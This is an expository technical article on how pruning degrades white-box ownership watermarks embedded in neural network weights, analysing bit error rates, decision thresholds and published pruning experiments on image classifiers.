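# How pruning affects ownership signatures written into neural network weights

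## Weight signatures, pruning and the bit error rate

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training finds weights that make the network good at some task, such as recognising what an image shows. This takes a lot of data, computing time and skill, but anyone with access to the resulting file can copy it. A weight signature lets the owner recognise a copy. The owner trains a secret string of bits into the weights and later uses a key to read the string back from the weights of a suspect network. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed the first such scheme in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers usually call a weight signature a "white-box watermark" because reading it requires access to the network's weights, not just its outputs.

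Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero or removes whole blocks of them. Engineers prune to make a network smaller and faster, for instance to run on a phone, but a thief may prune to destroy a signature. MPAI (2026), a body that writes standards for AI-based data coding, does not separate the two cases in its specification, which counts anyone who modifies the network as an attacker, including licensed users. In both cases, the owner needs to know how many of the signature's bits are read incorrectly and how many such errors an ownership claim can tolerate.

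### Writing and reading a signature

A network has room for a signature because it has far more weights than its task requires. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that many different settings of the weights perform the task about equally well, so training can settle on one that also carries a signature. The owner normally embeds the signature during training, because it is hard to predict how editing the finished weights would affect the network's performance. To do this, the owner adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty shrinks as more of the signature's bits can be read correctly from the weights, and training reduces it along with the errors on the task.

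In the simplest schemes, the verifier reads the signature by multiplying a list of weights w from an agreed layer by a projection key X, a secret matrix with one row for each bit. Bit j is 1 if the sum of X_ji · w_i over all i is zero or more, and 0 if the sum is negative.

Suppose the list has six weights: 0.9, −0.2, 0.5, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. The key has four rows of plus and minus ones. With the first row, + + − − + +, the sum is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3, which is positive, so the first bit is 1. The four rows give the signature 1011. The table shows how the sums come out after each of three different prunings.

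| Bit | Key row | Untouched | Smallest weight zeroed | Three smallest zeroed | Largest weight zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + − − + + | 1.3 → 1 | 1.2 → 1 | 1.1 → 1 | 0.4 → 1 |
| 2 | − + + + − − | −1.7 → 0 | −1.6 → 0 | −1.1 → 0 | −0.8 → 0 |
| 3 | + − − + + + | 0.3 → 1 | 0.2 → 1 | −0.3 → 0 | −0.6 → 0 |
| 4 | + + + − − − | 1.5 → 1 | 1.6 → 1 | 2.1 → 1 | 0.6 → 1 |
| Wrong bits | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

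A bit's margin is the distance between its sum and the point where the bit would flip, which is zero here. The third bit had the smallest margin and flipped first. The fourth bit's margin grew when the three smallest weights were removed, because their contributions had the opposite sign to its sum. Real keys combine hundreds of weights in each bit, so setting one weight to zero matters much less than it does here, but the arithmetic is the same.

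Some schemes instead read the signature from activations, which are the numbers a hidden layer outputs for a particular input. The secret then includes the inputs as well as the matrix, and the verifier still needs access to the network's internals.

A reading uses the suspect network's weights, the key, and the signature that the owner claims to have embedded. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a systematic test of marking schemes for image classifiers, assume that only the owner knows the key and the signature, while the attacker has all of the marked network's weights and knows which scheme the owner chose. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, assume that the attacker also knows which layers carry the signature. They rely on an authoritative third party to settle rival claims. If an attacker adds a second signature, the owner can show the third party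 a version that contains only the original one, but the attacker has no version that contains only the second.

Many owners will also have a reference copy of the marked network as it was on release. Reading by projection does not require one, but the copy is useful when somebody has reordered or removed parts of the network. The verifier must then match the altered network's units to those of the owner's network before applying the key, a step called alignment. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) describes a procedure that undoes such alterations and then compares the marked layers with the reference. The paper also reports a check for false alarms on marked networks that nobody had attacked, in which all 60 of the compared layers passed.

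A network trained with its signature from the start has no unmarked original, so Li and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether a verifier needs one. That is true of the schemes they considered, but Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, mark a network after training by reordering and rescaling its parts in ways that leave its outputs unchanged. Their verifier has both the marked and unmarked versions.

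### What pruning can mean

Most of the experiments use image networks built from convolutional layers. A convolutional layer receives a stack of grids of numbers, called channels, and slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across them. Each filter produces one output channel. For example, in a layer with a 3×3 window, two input channels and four filters, each filter has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 weights, so the layer holds 72 weights in a 3×3×2×4 array, or tensor. Removing one filter leaves 54 weights. The next layer then receives three channels instead of four, so the matching slice of its weights must also be removed.

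Uchida and colleagues pruned a layer with 3×3×64×64 = 36,864 weights. Before applying the key, they averaged the weights over the filters so that the order of the filters would not matter, which left 576 numbers. The same averaging would leave 18 numbers in the small layer above.

Zeroing weights keeps them in place and doesn't change the tensor's shape, so the key still fits, although some of the numbers it multiplies are now zero. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or neurons, and if the engineer physically deletes them, the tensor shrinks. Removing one input channel from the small layer leaves its average with nine numbers, which a key with 18 columns cannot multiply. Lukas and colleagues point out that the key in the Uchida scheme requires a layer of the original shape, and Uchida and colleagues warned that a severe change to the network's layout might make the signature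 impossible to read. Unlike a wrong bit, this failure may leave no bits to count until somebody has aligned the layer with the key.

The order in which weights are zeroed also affects how quickly the signature degrades. Smallest-first order, usually called magnitude pruning, zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values because removing them is expected to affect the network least. Random order ignores size. Largest-first order is a very poor way to compress a network but a useful stress test. Uchida and colleagues tried all three on the marked layer and found that smallest-first order degraded the signature most slowly. The toy example shows why, since a small weight contributes little to any of the sums, whereas zeroing the largest weight was enough to flip a bit.

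Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were counted. Zeroing 80% of that 36,864-weight layer removes about 29,500 weights. In a network of a million weights, that would be 3% of the total, so "80% pruning" and "3% pruning" could describe the same change. Whole-network pruning is also ambiguous, because an engineer can zero the same share of every layer or zero all weights below a single cut-off size. With a single cut-off, layers with small weights lose far more than others.

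The last choice is whether to retrain. After pruning, engineers often train the network a little further so that the surviving weights make up for the missing ones. This restores accuracy but also changes the weights that the key multiplies, so it can alter the signature beyond the effect of the zeroed weights. One attack in the study by Lukas and colleagues disables neurons that are seldom active, to a sparsity between 0.8 and 0.95, and then retrains for ten passes through the data on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, or five on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

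The word "pruning" covers different tests. Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, zero the smallest weights. Lukas and colleagues use "weight pruning" for an attack that zeroes weights at random. Yao and colleagues also zero weights at random, but only in the marked layer. MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), a standard for testing watermarking schemes, prescribes two versions of pruning with very different ranges.

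| Test | Order | Where | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | smallest-first, random and largest-first | the marked layer | a range of the layer's weights, including 65%, 80% and 95% |
| Chen and colleagues | smallest-first | the model | a range of values |
| Lukas and colleagues | random | every layer, to the same sparsity | 10–95% of each layer |
| Yao and colleagues | random | the marked layer | a range of the layer's weights |
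| MPAI | smallest-first | every layer | 1–90% of each layer, up to 99.99% if aimed at one layer |
| MPAI | random | anywhere in the network | 1–10% of all weights |

A signature that survives 90% in one row of this table has not shown that it would survive 90% in another.

### How many wrong bits defeat a claim

The bit error rate (BER) is the fraction of a signature's bits that are read incorrectly. It equals the number of wrong bits divided by the payload, the total number of bits in the signature. Some extraction methods produce a value between 0 and 1 for each bit instead of exactly 0 or 1. *RIGA* (2019) counts such a bit as wrong when its value differs from the intended bit by more than 0.5. Other papers report the share of matching bits, which is one minus the BER.

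Random guesses get about half the bits right, so a BER of about 0.5 is no evidence of ownership. Uchida and colleagues applied their key to an unmarked network and got 0.531, or 136 wrong bits out of 256. A BER of 0.1 or 0.3 may still be strong evidence, depending on the payload.

If each bit read from an innocent network matches the signature with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of n bits match is the binomial tail, the sum of C(n, i) / 2ⁿ for i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For n = 256, the expected number of matches is 128, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance of 167 or more matches, nearly five standard deviations above the mean, is about six in ten million. A 256-bit signature can therefore have 89 wrong bits, a BER of 0.35, and an innocent network would still match that well less than once in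 a million tries. A four-bit signature is weak evidence even when read without errors, because an innocent network matches it perfectly by chance once in 16 tries.

| Payload | Matches needed for a chance below one in a million | Highest BER allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | impossible (all four match once in 16) | – |
| 32 bits | 30 | 0.06 |
| 100 bits | 74 | 0.26 |
| 128 bits | 92 | 0.28 |
| 256 bits | 167 | 0.35 |

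A payload needs at least 20 bits, all read correctly, to bring the probability of a chance match down to one in a million. The BER is not a convenient measure for very long signatures. *SEAL* (2025), whose payload is around 100,000 bits compared with around 100 in earlier work, reports a significance test instead.

The decision threshold is the share of matching bits that a verifier requires to accept an ownership claim. Chen and colleagues set the strictest possible threshold, requiring a BER of zero to prove authorship. For the 128-bit strings in their pruning test, this is far stricter than needed to rule out chance, since a match with 36 or fewer errors would occur by coincidence less than once in a million tries. The same rule is far too lax for the 4-bit strings that they embedded when measuring the effect on accuracy. With 80% of the marked layer zeroed, smallest weights first, Uchida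 and colleagues still read 254 of 256 bits correctly. This is overwhelming statistical evidence for the claim, but it would fail the zero-BER rule. Uchida and colleagues add that an error-correcting code could easily repair the two wrong bits.

Lukas and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed gave no method for setting a threshold, so they estimated one from unmarked networks (30 for CIFAR-10, 20 for ImageNet). They tested the networks with 100 random 100-bit keys, fitted a normal curve to the number of matching bits, and set the threshold so that an unmarked network would pass 5% of the time. For the Uchida scheme, the required share of matching bits was 0.5798 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5817 on ImageNet, so a signature with a bit error rate of about 0.42 still counts as surviving.

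These figures are almost exactly what coin tosses would give. With 100 fair bits the standard deviation of the matching share is 0.05, and the 5% point lies 1.645 standard deviations above one half, at 0.582. The gap between 0.58 here and 0.74 in the table above has nothing to do with measuring instead of calculating. It comes from tolerating one false alarm in 20 instead of one in a million. One in 20 is a reasonable setting for comparing schemes in a laboratory, but an owner who checked 1,000 innocent networks by that rule would accuse about 50 of them. Nor could the experiment have supported a much stricter rule without leaning on the fitted curve, as 30 networks and 100 keys make only 3,000 readings. (In their charts Lukas and colleagues rescale every scheme's matching share so that its threshold falls at 0.5. A value of 0.5 there marks the threshold and not pure chance.)

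Yao and colleagues set a stricter threshold, requiring 88.28% of 256 bits, or 226 matches. They put the chance of reaching this by forgery below 2⁻¹²⁸. Their formula gives about 2⁻¹²⁶ at 226 matches and drops below 2⁻¹²⁸ only at 227, but the difference has no practical importance. The strict threshold makes sense because a forger can keep trying new keys on a stolen network, and with a one-in-a-million chance per key would likely succeed within ten million tries.

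### When the bits are not fair coins

All of these probabilities assume the coin model. One way to justify the model is to have the owner choose the signature at random. Each bit of the string extracted from an innocent network then matches the signature with probability one half, independently of the others, whatever the string is. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for marks in video, uses this argument to derive thresholds of 27 out of 32 bits and 67 out of 96 for a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Yao and colleagues ensure that the signature is random by computing it from the key with a hash function, whose output nobody can control.

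The justification fails when the signature is not random. In their experiments, Uchida and colleagues embedded a string of 256 ones. Their reading rule counts a sum of exactly zero as a 1, so a layer with every weight set to zero would return the signature without an error. This extreme case does not explain their results at moderate sparsity, but it shows that a reading rule that favors 1s can return a fixed signature even when the weights hold no trace of it. As a safeguard, the MPAI test standard has the tester apply each modification to unmarked networks as well as marked ones and count the false alarms among both.

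When a verifier tests many suspect networks against a fixed key and signature, the bit matches can be correlated because all the bits come from the same weights. Networks with the same design, trained on the same data, tend to resemble each other, and two similar rows of a key tend to produce the same bit. Positive correlation widens the spread of the match count. For n bits with an average correlation of ρ between pairs of matches, the variance grows from n/4 to n/4 × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 256 bits and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 8 to 15, and 167 matches drop from nearly five standard deviations above the mean to about two and a half. Measuring the correlations does not fully solve the problem. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) notes that estimates for pairs of bits do not establish that all the bits are jointly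 independent, which a calculated false-alarm rate requires.

Bits can also be biased. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) keeps the binomial formula but estimates the probability of a match from models unrelated to the marked one, where others assume one half. Assuming one half can cause a large error. If unrelated networks matched each bit with probability 0.6, about one in 20 of them would match at least 167 of 256 bits. Measurements by Lukas and colleagues hint at such departures. For a scheme that reads activations, their procedure set the CIFAR-10 threshold at 0.5254, well below the 0.58 that fair and independent bits would produce. In that case false alarms are rarer than they would be with fair and independent bits, but there is no reason to expect this for every scheme.

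### The network must stay useful

An attacker can remove any signature by zeroing every weight, but this also makes the network useless. A successful attack has to push the matching share below the decision threshold while keeping the network useful. Yao and colleagues require the attack to maintain performance but give no figure. Lukas and colleagues allow the attacked network to lose at most five percentage points of test accuracy relative to the marked network.

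Their marked networks started at 94.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.48% on ImageNet, so the floors, five points lower, are 89.20% and 70.48%. A five-point drop would nearly double the error on CIFAR-10, from 5.8% to 10.8%, but raise it by only about a fifth on ImageNet.

MPAI tested robustness without such a limit. Its testers put a projection signature into two image classifiers, VGG16 and the much smaller ResNet8, and zeroed the smallest weights without retraining. The BER stayed at zero up to 90% sparsity, but the classification error rose sharply. At 50% sparsity, it had risen by 10.9% of its original value for VGG16 and by 73% for ResNet8. The rises were 476% and 335% at 80% sparsity, and 763% and 372% at 90%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, and a network whose error has grown more than eightfold can't be doing much better than that. The zero BER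 for VGG16 at 50% sparsity is therefore better evidence of robustness than the zero BERs at 80% and 90%, which come from networks that no thief would want.

Retraining can bring a damaged network back above the accuracy floor. How much retraining to allow depends on the attacker's resources. Yao and colleagues assume limited computing power, reasoning that a thief with plenty would train a new network instead. Lukas and colleagues reject that assumption. Training an ImageNet classifier from scratch took them about 100 hours on a single rented processor and cost $43, which they consider too little to deter an attacker. If they are right, low accuracy straight after pruning is weak evidence that an attack has failed, since a few more hours of training might restore it.

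## Signatures read through a random projection, under magnitude pruning

Most weight signatures descend from the scheme of Uchida and colleagues. Yao and colleagues restate it as VanillaMark and treat it as the foundation of later weight-based schemes. They list forging and overwriting as its weaknesses, but not pruning. VanillaMark is also the easiest scheme to analyse on paper, because the verifier only multiplies weights by fixed numbers and adds the results.

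### How training writes the bits

A convolutional layer with an S × S window, D input channels and L filters has S × S × D × L weights. Each filter has M = S × S × D positions, so averaging over the L filters gives a list w of M numbers. Multiplying w by the key matrix X gives one sum for each bit, s_j = Σ_i X_ji · w_i, and the sign of s_j determines the bit.

Training can't work with the sign directly, since a small change in the weights usually leaves every sign as it was. Uchida and colleagues therefore pass each sum through a sigmoid, y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−s_j)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and crosses 0.5 where the sum is zero. They then compare y_j with the intended bit b_j using cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no predictions:

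E_R = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

If the intended bit is 1, its loss is 5.007 for a sum of −5, 0.69 for a sum of 0, and 0.007 for a sum of 5. Training minimises E_0 + λE_R, where E_0 is the ordinary task loss, E_R is what Uchida and colleagues call the embedding loss, and λ controls the strength of the signature. They set λ to 0.01.

Gradient descent on the penalty E_R changes the average weight w_i in proportion to Σ_j (b_j − y_j) X_ji. Once a bit's sum is well on the correct side of zero, y_j almost equals b_j, and that bit contributes almost nothing to the update. Margins therefore grow quickly at first and then level off. Because w_i is an average, the penalty adds the same amount to all L weights at position i.

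Uchida and colleagues also tried editing a finished network by making a small change to the averages that would produce the right signs. They got all the bits right only with edits that raised the test error on CIFAR-10 from 8.04% to at least 10.57%. A network trained with the signature from the start had a test error of 7.97%.

### Direct, difference and random keys

Mathematically, any matrix can be a key, and Uchida and colleagues compared three designs. In a direct key, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each bit is the sign of one average. In a difference key, each row has one 1 and one −1, so each bit records which of two averages is larger. In a random key, every entry comes from a standard normal distribution, so every average contributes to every bit.

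| Key | Test error | Embedding loss | Typical sum (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 8.04% | – | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 | 2.7 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 | 7.65 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the sum that would produce the reported loss if all 256 bits had the same margin. The calculation assumes that the reported losses are averages per bit, although the formula above gives a total. Two other results in the paper support this assumption. With the direct key, many of the layer's weights ended up near 2, and a sum of 2 gives a loss of 0.127 per bit, close to the reported 0.124. The unmarked network had 136 wrong bits, each of which adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so its total would be at least 94, far above the reported 1.066.

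With the direct key, a single average has to supply the whole margin of its bit, which forces the weights into unusual values that an attacker could notice. The random key spreads each bit's margin across all 576 averages. These averages need a typical size of only 0.013 to bring one sum to 7.65, but about 0.29 to bring 256 different sums to 7.65 at once, because the bits require conflicting changes to the same averages. Even so, the random key left the distribution of the layer's weights almost unchanged, and Uchida and colleagues used it in all their later experiments, including the pruning test.

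The same conflict limits the payload. Embedding 1,024 bits in the 576 averages raised the embedding loss to 0.067, which corresponds to a typical sum of about 2.7. A larger payload in the same layer therefore leaves each bit with less margin to lose.

### What magnitude pruning takes away

The papers report bit errors after pruning but do not derive them. The derivation below is original, and the published error counts are the only test of it.

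Let f be the share of the layer's squared norm (the sum of its squared weights) that pruning removes. In the six-weight example from the previous section, the three smallest weights account for 8% of the squared norm and the largest alone accounts for 48%.

Real layers are similarly lopsided. Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik (2023), in *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, plotted the weights of three trained image networks and found that each layer came close to a normal distribution. For normal weights with a mean of zero, zeroing the smallest share p means cutting off everything within t standard deviations of zero, and

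f = p − 2tφ(t),

where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. With 80% of the layer zeroed, t is 1.28 and φ(t) is 0.1755, so f = 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. Four-fifths of the weights hold only about a third of the squared norm.

| Share of the layer's weights zeroed | Squared norm removed, smallest first | Random order | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17% | 65% | 98% |
| 80% | 35% | 80% | 99.6% |
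| 95% | 72% | 95% | 99.99% |

The share f also determines what happens to the sums. Write W for the full list of the layer's weights and W′ for the same list after pruning. Every entry of W′ is either zero or equal to the matching entry of W, so the dot product of W and W′ is simply the squared norm of W′, which is (1 − f) times that of W. It follows that

W′ = (1 − f) W + e,

where e is a list at right angles to W, with a squared norm of f(1 − f) times that of W. This holds exactly, for any weights and any choice of which ones to zero. Averaging over the filters and multiplying by the key are both linear operations, so each sum changes in the same way:

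new sum = (1 − f) × old sum + noise.

Shrinking a number can't change its sign, so only the noise from e can flip a bit. But shrinkage increases the embedding loss, so the loss starts rising long before any bit flips.

How large the noise is depends on the averaging. Suppose that e has no relation to the key and that the weights at one position in different filters fall to the pruning independently. The errors then partly cancel in the average. With 64 filters, the error in each average is only an eighth of the error in a single weight. If σ is the typical size of a weight in the layer, the noise in a sum has a standard deviation of σ × √(M/L) × √(f(1 − f)). With 576 averages and 64 filters, √(M/L) is 3. A bit with margin m then flips with probability

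P(flip) ≈ Q( (m / 3σ) × √((1 − f)/f) ),

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The ratio m/3σ measures how strongly training has bent the weights towards the key. The second factor depends only on the pruning. For smallest-first order it is 2.2 with 65% of the layer zeroed, 1.4 with 80% and 0.62 with 95%. Random order follows the same formula with f = p, which means that zeroing the smallest 80% of the weights does about as much harm as zeroing 35% at random.

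### The pruning experiment

Uchida and colleagues tested pruning on a wide residual network, a type of image classifier with three main groups of convolutional layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data while embedding 256 bits in a layer of the first group. This is the layer from the calculation above, with 36,864 weights, 64 filters and 576 averages. They then zeroed a growing share of its weights and read the signature after each step.

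When the smallest weights were zeroed first, all 256 bits were still correct with 65% of the layer zeroed. The two errors mentioned earlier appeared at 80%, a BER of 0.008. The embedding loss rose most slowly in this order, as expected from the squared-norm table. With 95% of the layer zeroed, many of the sigmoid values were still close to 1. Uchida and colleagues plotted them next to those of an unmarked network pruned to the same degree, and suggested using the values as a confidence score for whether a signature is present. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), a journal version of the paper, reports the same pruning experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

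The formula can reproduce these counts. If all the bits share one margin, two wrong bits out of 256 at 80% pruning imply that m/3σ is about 1.8. With that value, the formula gives 0.01 expected wrong bits at 65% pruning and about 35 at 95%.

The fit looks worse when random pruning is included. If m/3σ is still 1.8, zeroing 65% of the layer at random should cause about 25 errors. *Coded DNN Watermark* (Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) has a table of earlier schemes that lists the Uchida signature as error-free up to 65% pruning, in either random or smallest-first order. If the table is right, m/3σ must be well above 1.8, and smallest-first pruning must create more noise than the formula allows.

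A likely problem is the assumption that filters lose their weights independently. The embedding penalty pushes all 64 weights at a position in the same direction. If they end up with similar values, magnitude pruning tends to remove all or none of them, and the errors no longer cancel in the average. Random pruning ignores magnitude, so its errors cancel even when the weights are similar.

Taking this to the extreme gives a pessimistic estimate. If all 64 filters were identical, averaging would not dilute the noise at all, and the ratio that replaces m/3σ would be at best about 1.1 for 256 bits in 576 averages. (Doubling the payload to 512 bits would roughly halve it.)

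| Share of the layer zeroed, smallest first | Expected errors, independent filters | Expected errors, identical filters | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 (fitted) | 16 | 2 |
| 95% | 35 | 62 | – |

The two reported errors are far fewer than 16, so the averaging helped, though perhaps by less than the full factor of eight. Even the error counts in the pessimistic column are below the 89 that a 256-bit payload can tolerate at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

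To judge whether 65% was enough, Uchida and colleagues compared it with a published compression method, which had removed 16–65% of the weights in the convolutional layers of AlexNet and 42–78% in those of VGGNet, two well-known image networks. By that standard, the signature survives ordinary compression with few or no errors. But those networks still worked after pruning, and Uchida and colleagues report no accuracy for their own pruned network. They also pruned only the marked layer, a small part of the network, and read the signature without retraining. In a separate test, they trained unpruned networks for a second full run without the penalty. The embedding loss rose from 0.00048 to 0.00087, and every bit stayed correct. That is encouraging for retraining after pruning, but a pruned layer would start with smaller margins and have damage to repair.

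### A signature made only of ones

Because the embedded string was all ones, a fully zeroed layer would read as a perfect match. If pruning continued to 100% sparsity in the marked layer, the BER would climb towards 0.5 as the signature faded, then drop to zero once every weight was zero.

This does not undermine the results at 65% or 80%. No entry of a random key is zero in practice, so a sum is zero only if all 576 averages are zero or they cancel exactly. Even after 95% of the layer is pruned, about 1,840 weights remain, roughly three for each position, so the sums are small but still have signs.

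Choosing a string of ones did not make the embedding easier either. Reversing the sign of a row in a random key turns an intended 1 into an intended 0, and the reversed row is just as likely to be drawn from the normal distribution as the original. Any other string of the same length is therefore exactly as hard to embed.

The direct key lacks this protection. Each of its bits depends on a single position, and if all 64 weights there are zero, the bit reads as 1 by default. When an attacker zeroes 95% of the layer at random, a given bit has a 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, chance of losing all its weights. Around ten of the 256 bits would then match a string of ones while carrying no information. Using a random string removes this advantage, because about half of those default readings would be wrong. Having the verifier treat a sum of exactly zero as unreadable would also help.

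### Stripes in place of signs

Under the sign rule, a sum that starts at −8 has to move all the way to zero if the intended bit is 1, which is further than necessary. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, keep the averages and the random key but divide the number line into narrow stripes that alternately represent 0 and 1. A sum on the wrong stripe only has to reach the next one, which in their illustration means moving from −8 to −6.

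In their scheme, a bit is 1 when sin(βs) is zero or more, where s is the sum. For training, they replace the hard edges of the stripes with the smooth function e^(α sin βs) / (1 + e^(α sin βs)), and after some trials they set both α and β to 10. This makes each stripe π/10, or about 0.31, wide. No bit can have a margin above 0.16, half the width of a stripe, whereas the margin has no upper limit under the sign rule.

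In exchange, the striped rule lets the layer hold more bits. Li and colleagues compared the two rules in layers with 576, 1,152 and 2,304 averages. The sign rule made no errors at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bits, respectively, but got 12–16% of the bits wrong at 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800. Failure is expected at these larger sizes because, by a classical result on linear classifiers, M numbers can satisfy only about 2M random sign conditions. The striped rule made no errors at any of the sizes tested here.

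To test the effect of the smaller margins, Li and colleagues zeroed weights at random in the marked layer. Their main test used a 256-bit payload in a layer of 589,824 weights, from the last group of the same kind of wide residual network. For a fair comparison, they also tuned the sign rule by using a sigmoid ten times as steep as the original during training.

| Share of the layer zeroed at random | Sign rule: test error | Sign rule: wrong bits | Striped rule: test error | Striped rule: wrong bits |
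|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.45% | 0 | 8.20% | 0 |
| 10% | 8.52% | 0 | 8.31% | 0 |
| 30% | 8.99% | 0 | 8.87% | 0 |
| 50% | 10.86% | 0 | 12.37% | 0 |
| 60% | 15.35% | 0 | 19.23% | 0 |
| 70% | 21.15% | 0 | 25.95% | 17 |

The first bit errors appear at 70% pruning, only under the striped rule, where the BER is 6.64%. By then the network's test error has more than tripled. An attacker who kept to the limit that Lukas and colleagues use, a loss of at most five percentage points, would have to stop at about 50% with either rule, where every bit is still correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the two rules are equally robust for practical purposes.

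They put the point of real damage earlier, describing the test error at 30% pruning as already much higher than the 8.73% of an unmarked network. Their results don't support this. At 30%, the errors are 0.26 and 0.14 percentage points above the unmarked network's, and about 0.5 and 0.7 points above those of the same marked networks before pruning, increases that a thief would hardly notice.

The striped rule's survival at 60% pruning is surprising. Zeroing a share p of the weights at random multiplies each sum by about 1 − p, which doesn't change its sign but can move it across several stripes. For example, a sum of 0.47 lies in the middle of the second stripe above zero and is read as 0. With half the layer zeroed, it shrinks to about 0.24, which is in the first stripe and is read as 1. Sums that start in stripes further out would also be misread at one or more of the tested levels. For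 all 256 bits to stay correct from 10% to 60%, nearly all the sums must have started in the two stripes next to zero, where shrinking can't take them over a boundary. In those two stripes, the striped rule and the sign rule give identical readings.

If that is right, the experiment shows that a striped signature is robust when it doesn't use its extra stripes. A signature needs those stripes to carry a payload above the sign rule's limit, and Li and colleagues did not prune any network with such a payload. The largest payload they tested under pruning was 4,096 bits in the layer with 2,304 averages, just below the limit, and they report that test only at 10% pruning. A signature that makes full use of the stripes could lose bits at much lower sparsity.

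Their other tests give some idea of the accuracy that Uchida and colleagues did not report. Zeroing 10% of the weights at random in the last group of layers raised the sign-rule network's test error by 0.07 percentage points. The increase was 0.47 points for the middle group and about two points, from 8.15% to 10.23%, for the first group, which contains the layer that Uchida and colleagues pruned. With signatures in all three groups and 10% of each marked layer zeroed, the error rose from 8.24% to 11.62%. The signatures had no errors in any of these cases.

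A layer's outputs, like the signature bits, are computed from weighted sums, so the damage to task performance should also depend roughly on the squared norm removed. Smallest-first pruning removes 10% of the squared norm once it has zeroed about 55% of the weights. On this estimate, Uchida and colleagues' network would have lost about two points of accuracy at 55%, more at 65%, and considerably more at 80%, where the first two wrong bits appeared. The estimate is rough, because the two studies used different training settings and it ignores retraining, but it suggests that pruning would make the network useless before it erased the bits in this layer.

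The results also show that published robustness limits are not always comparable. Kuribayashi and colleagues list limits of 65% for the Uchida scheme and 60% for the striped one side by side, but the 65% comes from smallest-first pruning of a small early layer and the 60% from random pruning of a layer 16 times as large. When Li and colleagues tested both schemes in the same way, the sign rule still had no errors at 70%.

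### Buying margin directly, and using codes

Under the bit-error formula, larger sums should reduce bit errors. Owners who embed through a penalty can enlarge the sums only indirectly, because training determines how far each weight moves. In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) instead spread each bit over weights at secret positions, set those weights to large values before training, and keep them fixed while the rest of the network learns the task. Values that are too large would stand out, so they choose a distribution as close as possible to that of the unmarked weights for a given strength. Kuribayashi and colleagues list a pruning limit of 90% for this scheme, but their table doesn't give the order of pruning or the remaining accuracy.

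Coding makes the signature more robust without larger sums, but only against particular kinds of damage. A standard error-correcting code called BCH can repair two errors in a 255-bit block if 16 of the bits are given up as payload. This would extend the Uchida signature's error-free range from 65% to about 80% of the marked layer. In *Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code*, Kuribayashi, Yasui and colleagues (2021) consider codes that fill in erased symbols unsuitable, because pruning can erase more than half of the symbols. They propose a constant-weight code, which turns the signature into a long string with a fixed, small number of ones. The owner makes the selected weights large for a one and small for a zero, so smallest-first pruning removes only weights that stand for zero. Yasui and colleagues recovered 128-bit signatures in all ten trials with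 up to 97% of the marked layer pruned in a network based on VGG16 and up to 92% in one based on ResNet50. With one percentage point more pruning, they recovered none in either network. Five passes of retraining hardly affected the VGG16 result, but 60–90% of the ResNet50 readings failed after retraining at 91–92% pruning. The code corrects no errors, so losing a single large weight spoils the whole signature. If the string has 20 ones, an attacker who zeroes 10% of the weights at random has an 88% chance of removing at least one of the large weights.

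## Signatures in selected weights, and signatures read by a trained network

In the Uchida scheme, every weight in the marked layer contributes to every bit. Some later schemes store the bits in only part of the layer, either in the weights that matter most to the network or in positions that only the owner knows. Others use the whole layer but replace the projection key with a small neural network, which the owner trains to output the signature. Both changes alter how pruning damages the signature, and using a trained network to read the signature also makes a low bit error rate harder to interpret.

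### The case for important weights, and against

Liu, Weng and Zhu (2021), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals*, embed the signature in a few important weights, chosen greedily in order of rank. They expect changing only a few weights to do less harm to the network, and they expect the signature to withstand attacks better because important weights preserve much of what the network has learned. Their verifier needs no outside data such as a secret key, so a rival can't cast doubt on the reading by forging such data.

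Suppose the owner measures a weight's importance by its size and writes the signature into the largest 5% of a layer's weights. Smallest-first pruning doesn't remove any of those weights until it has zeroed the other 95%, and by then the network has probably stopped working. An attacker who instead zeroes the largest 5% removes about 28% of the layer's squared norm if its weights are normally distributed, which also damages the network.

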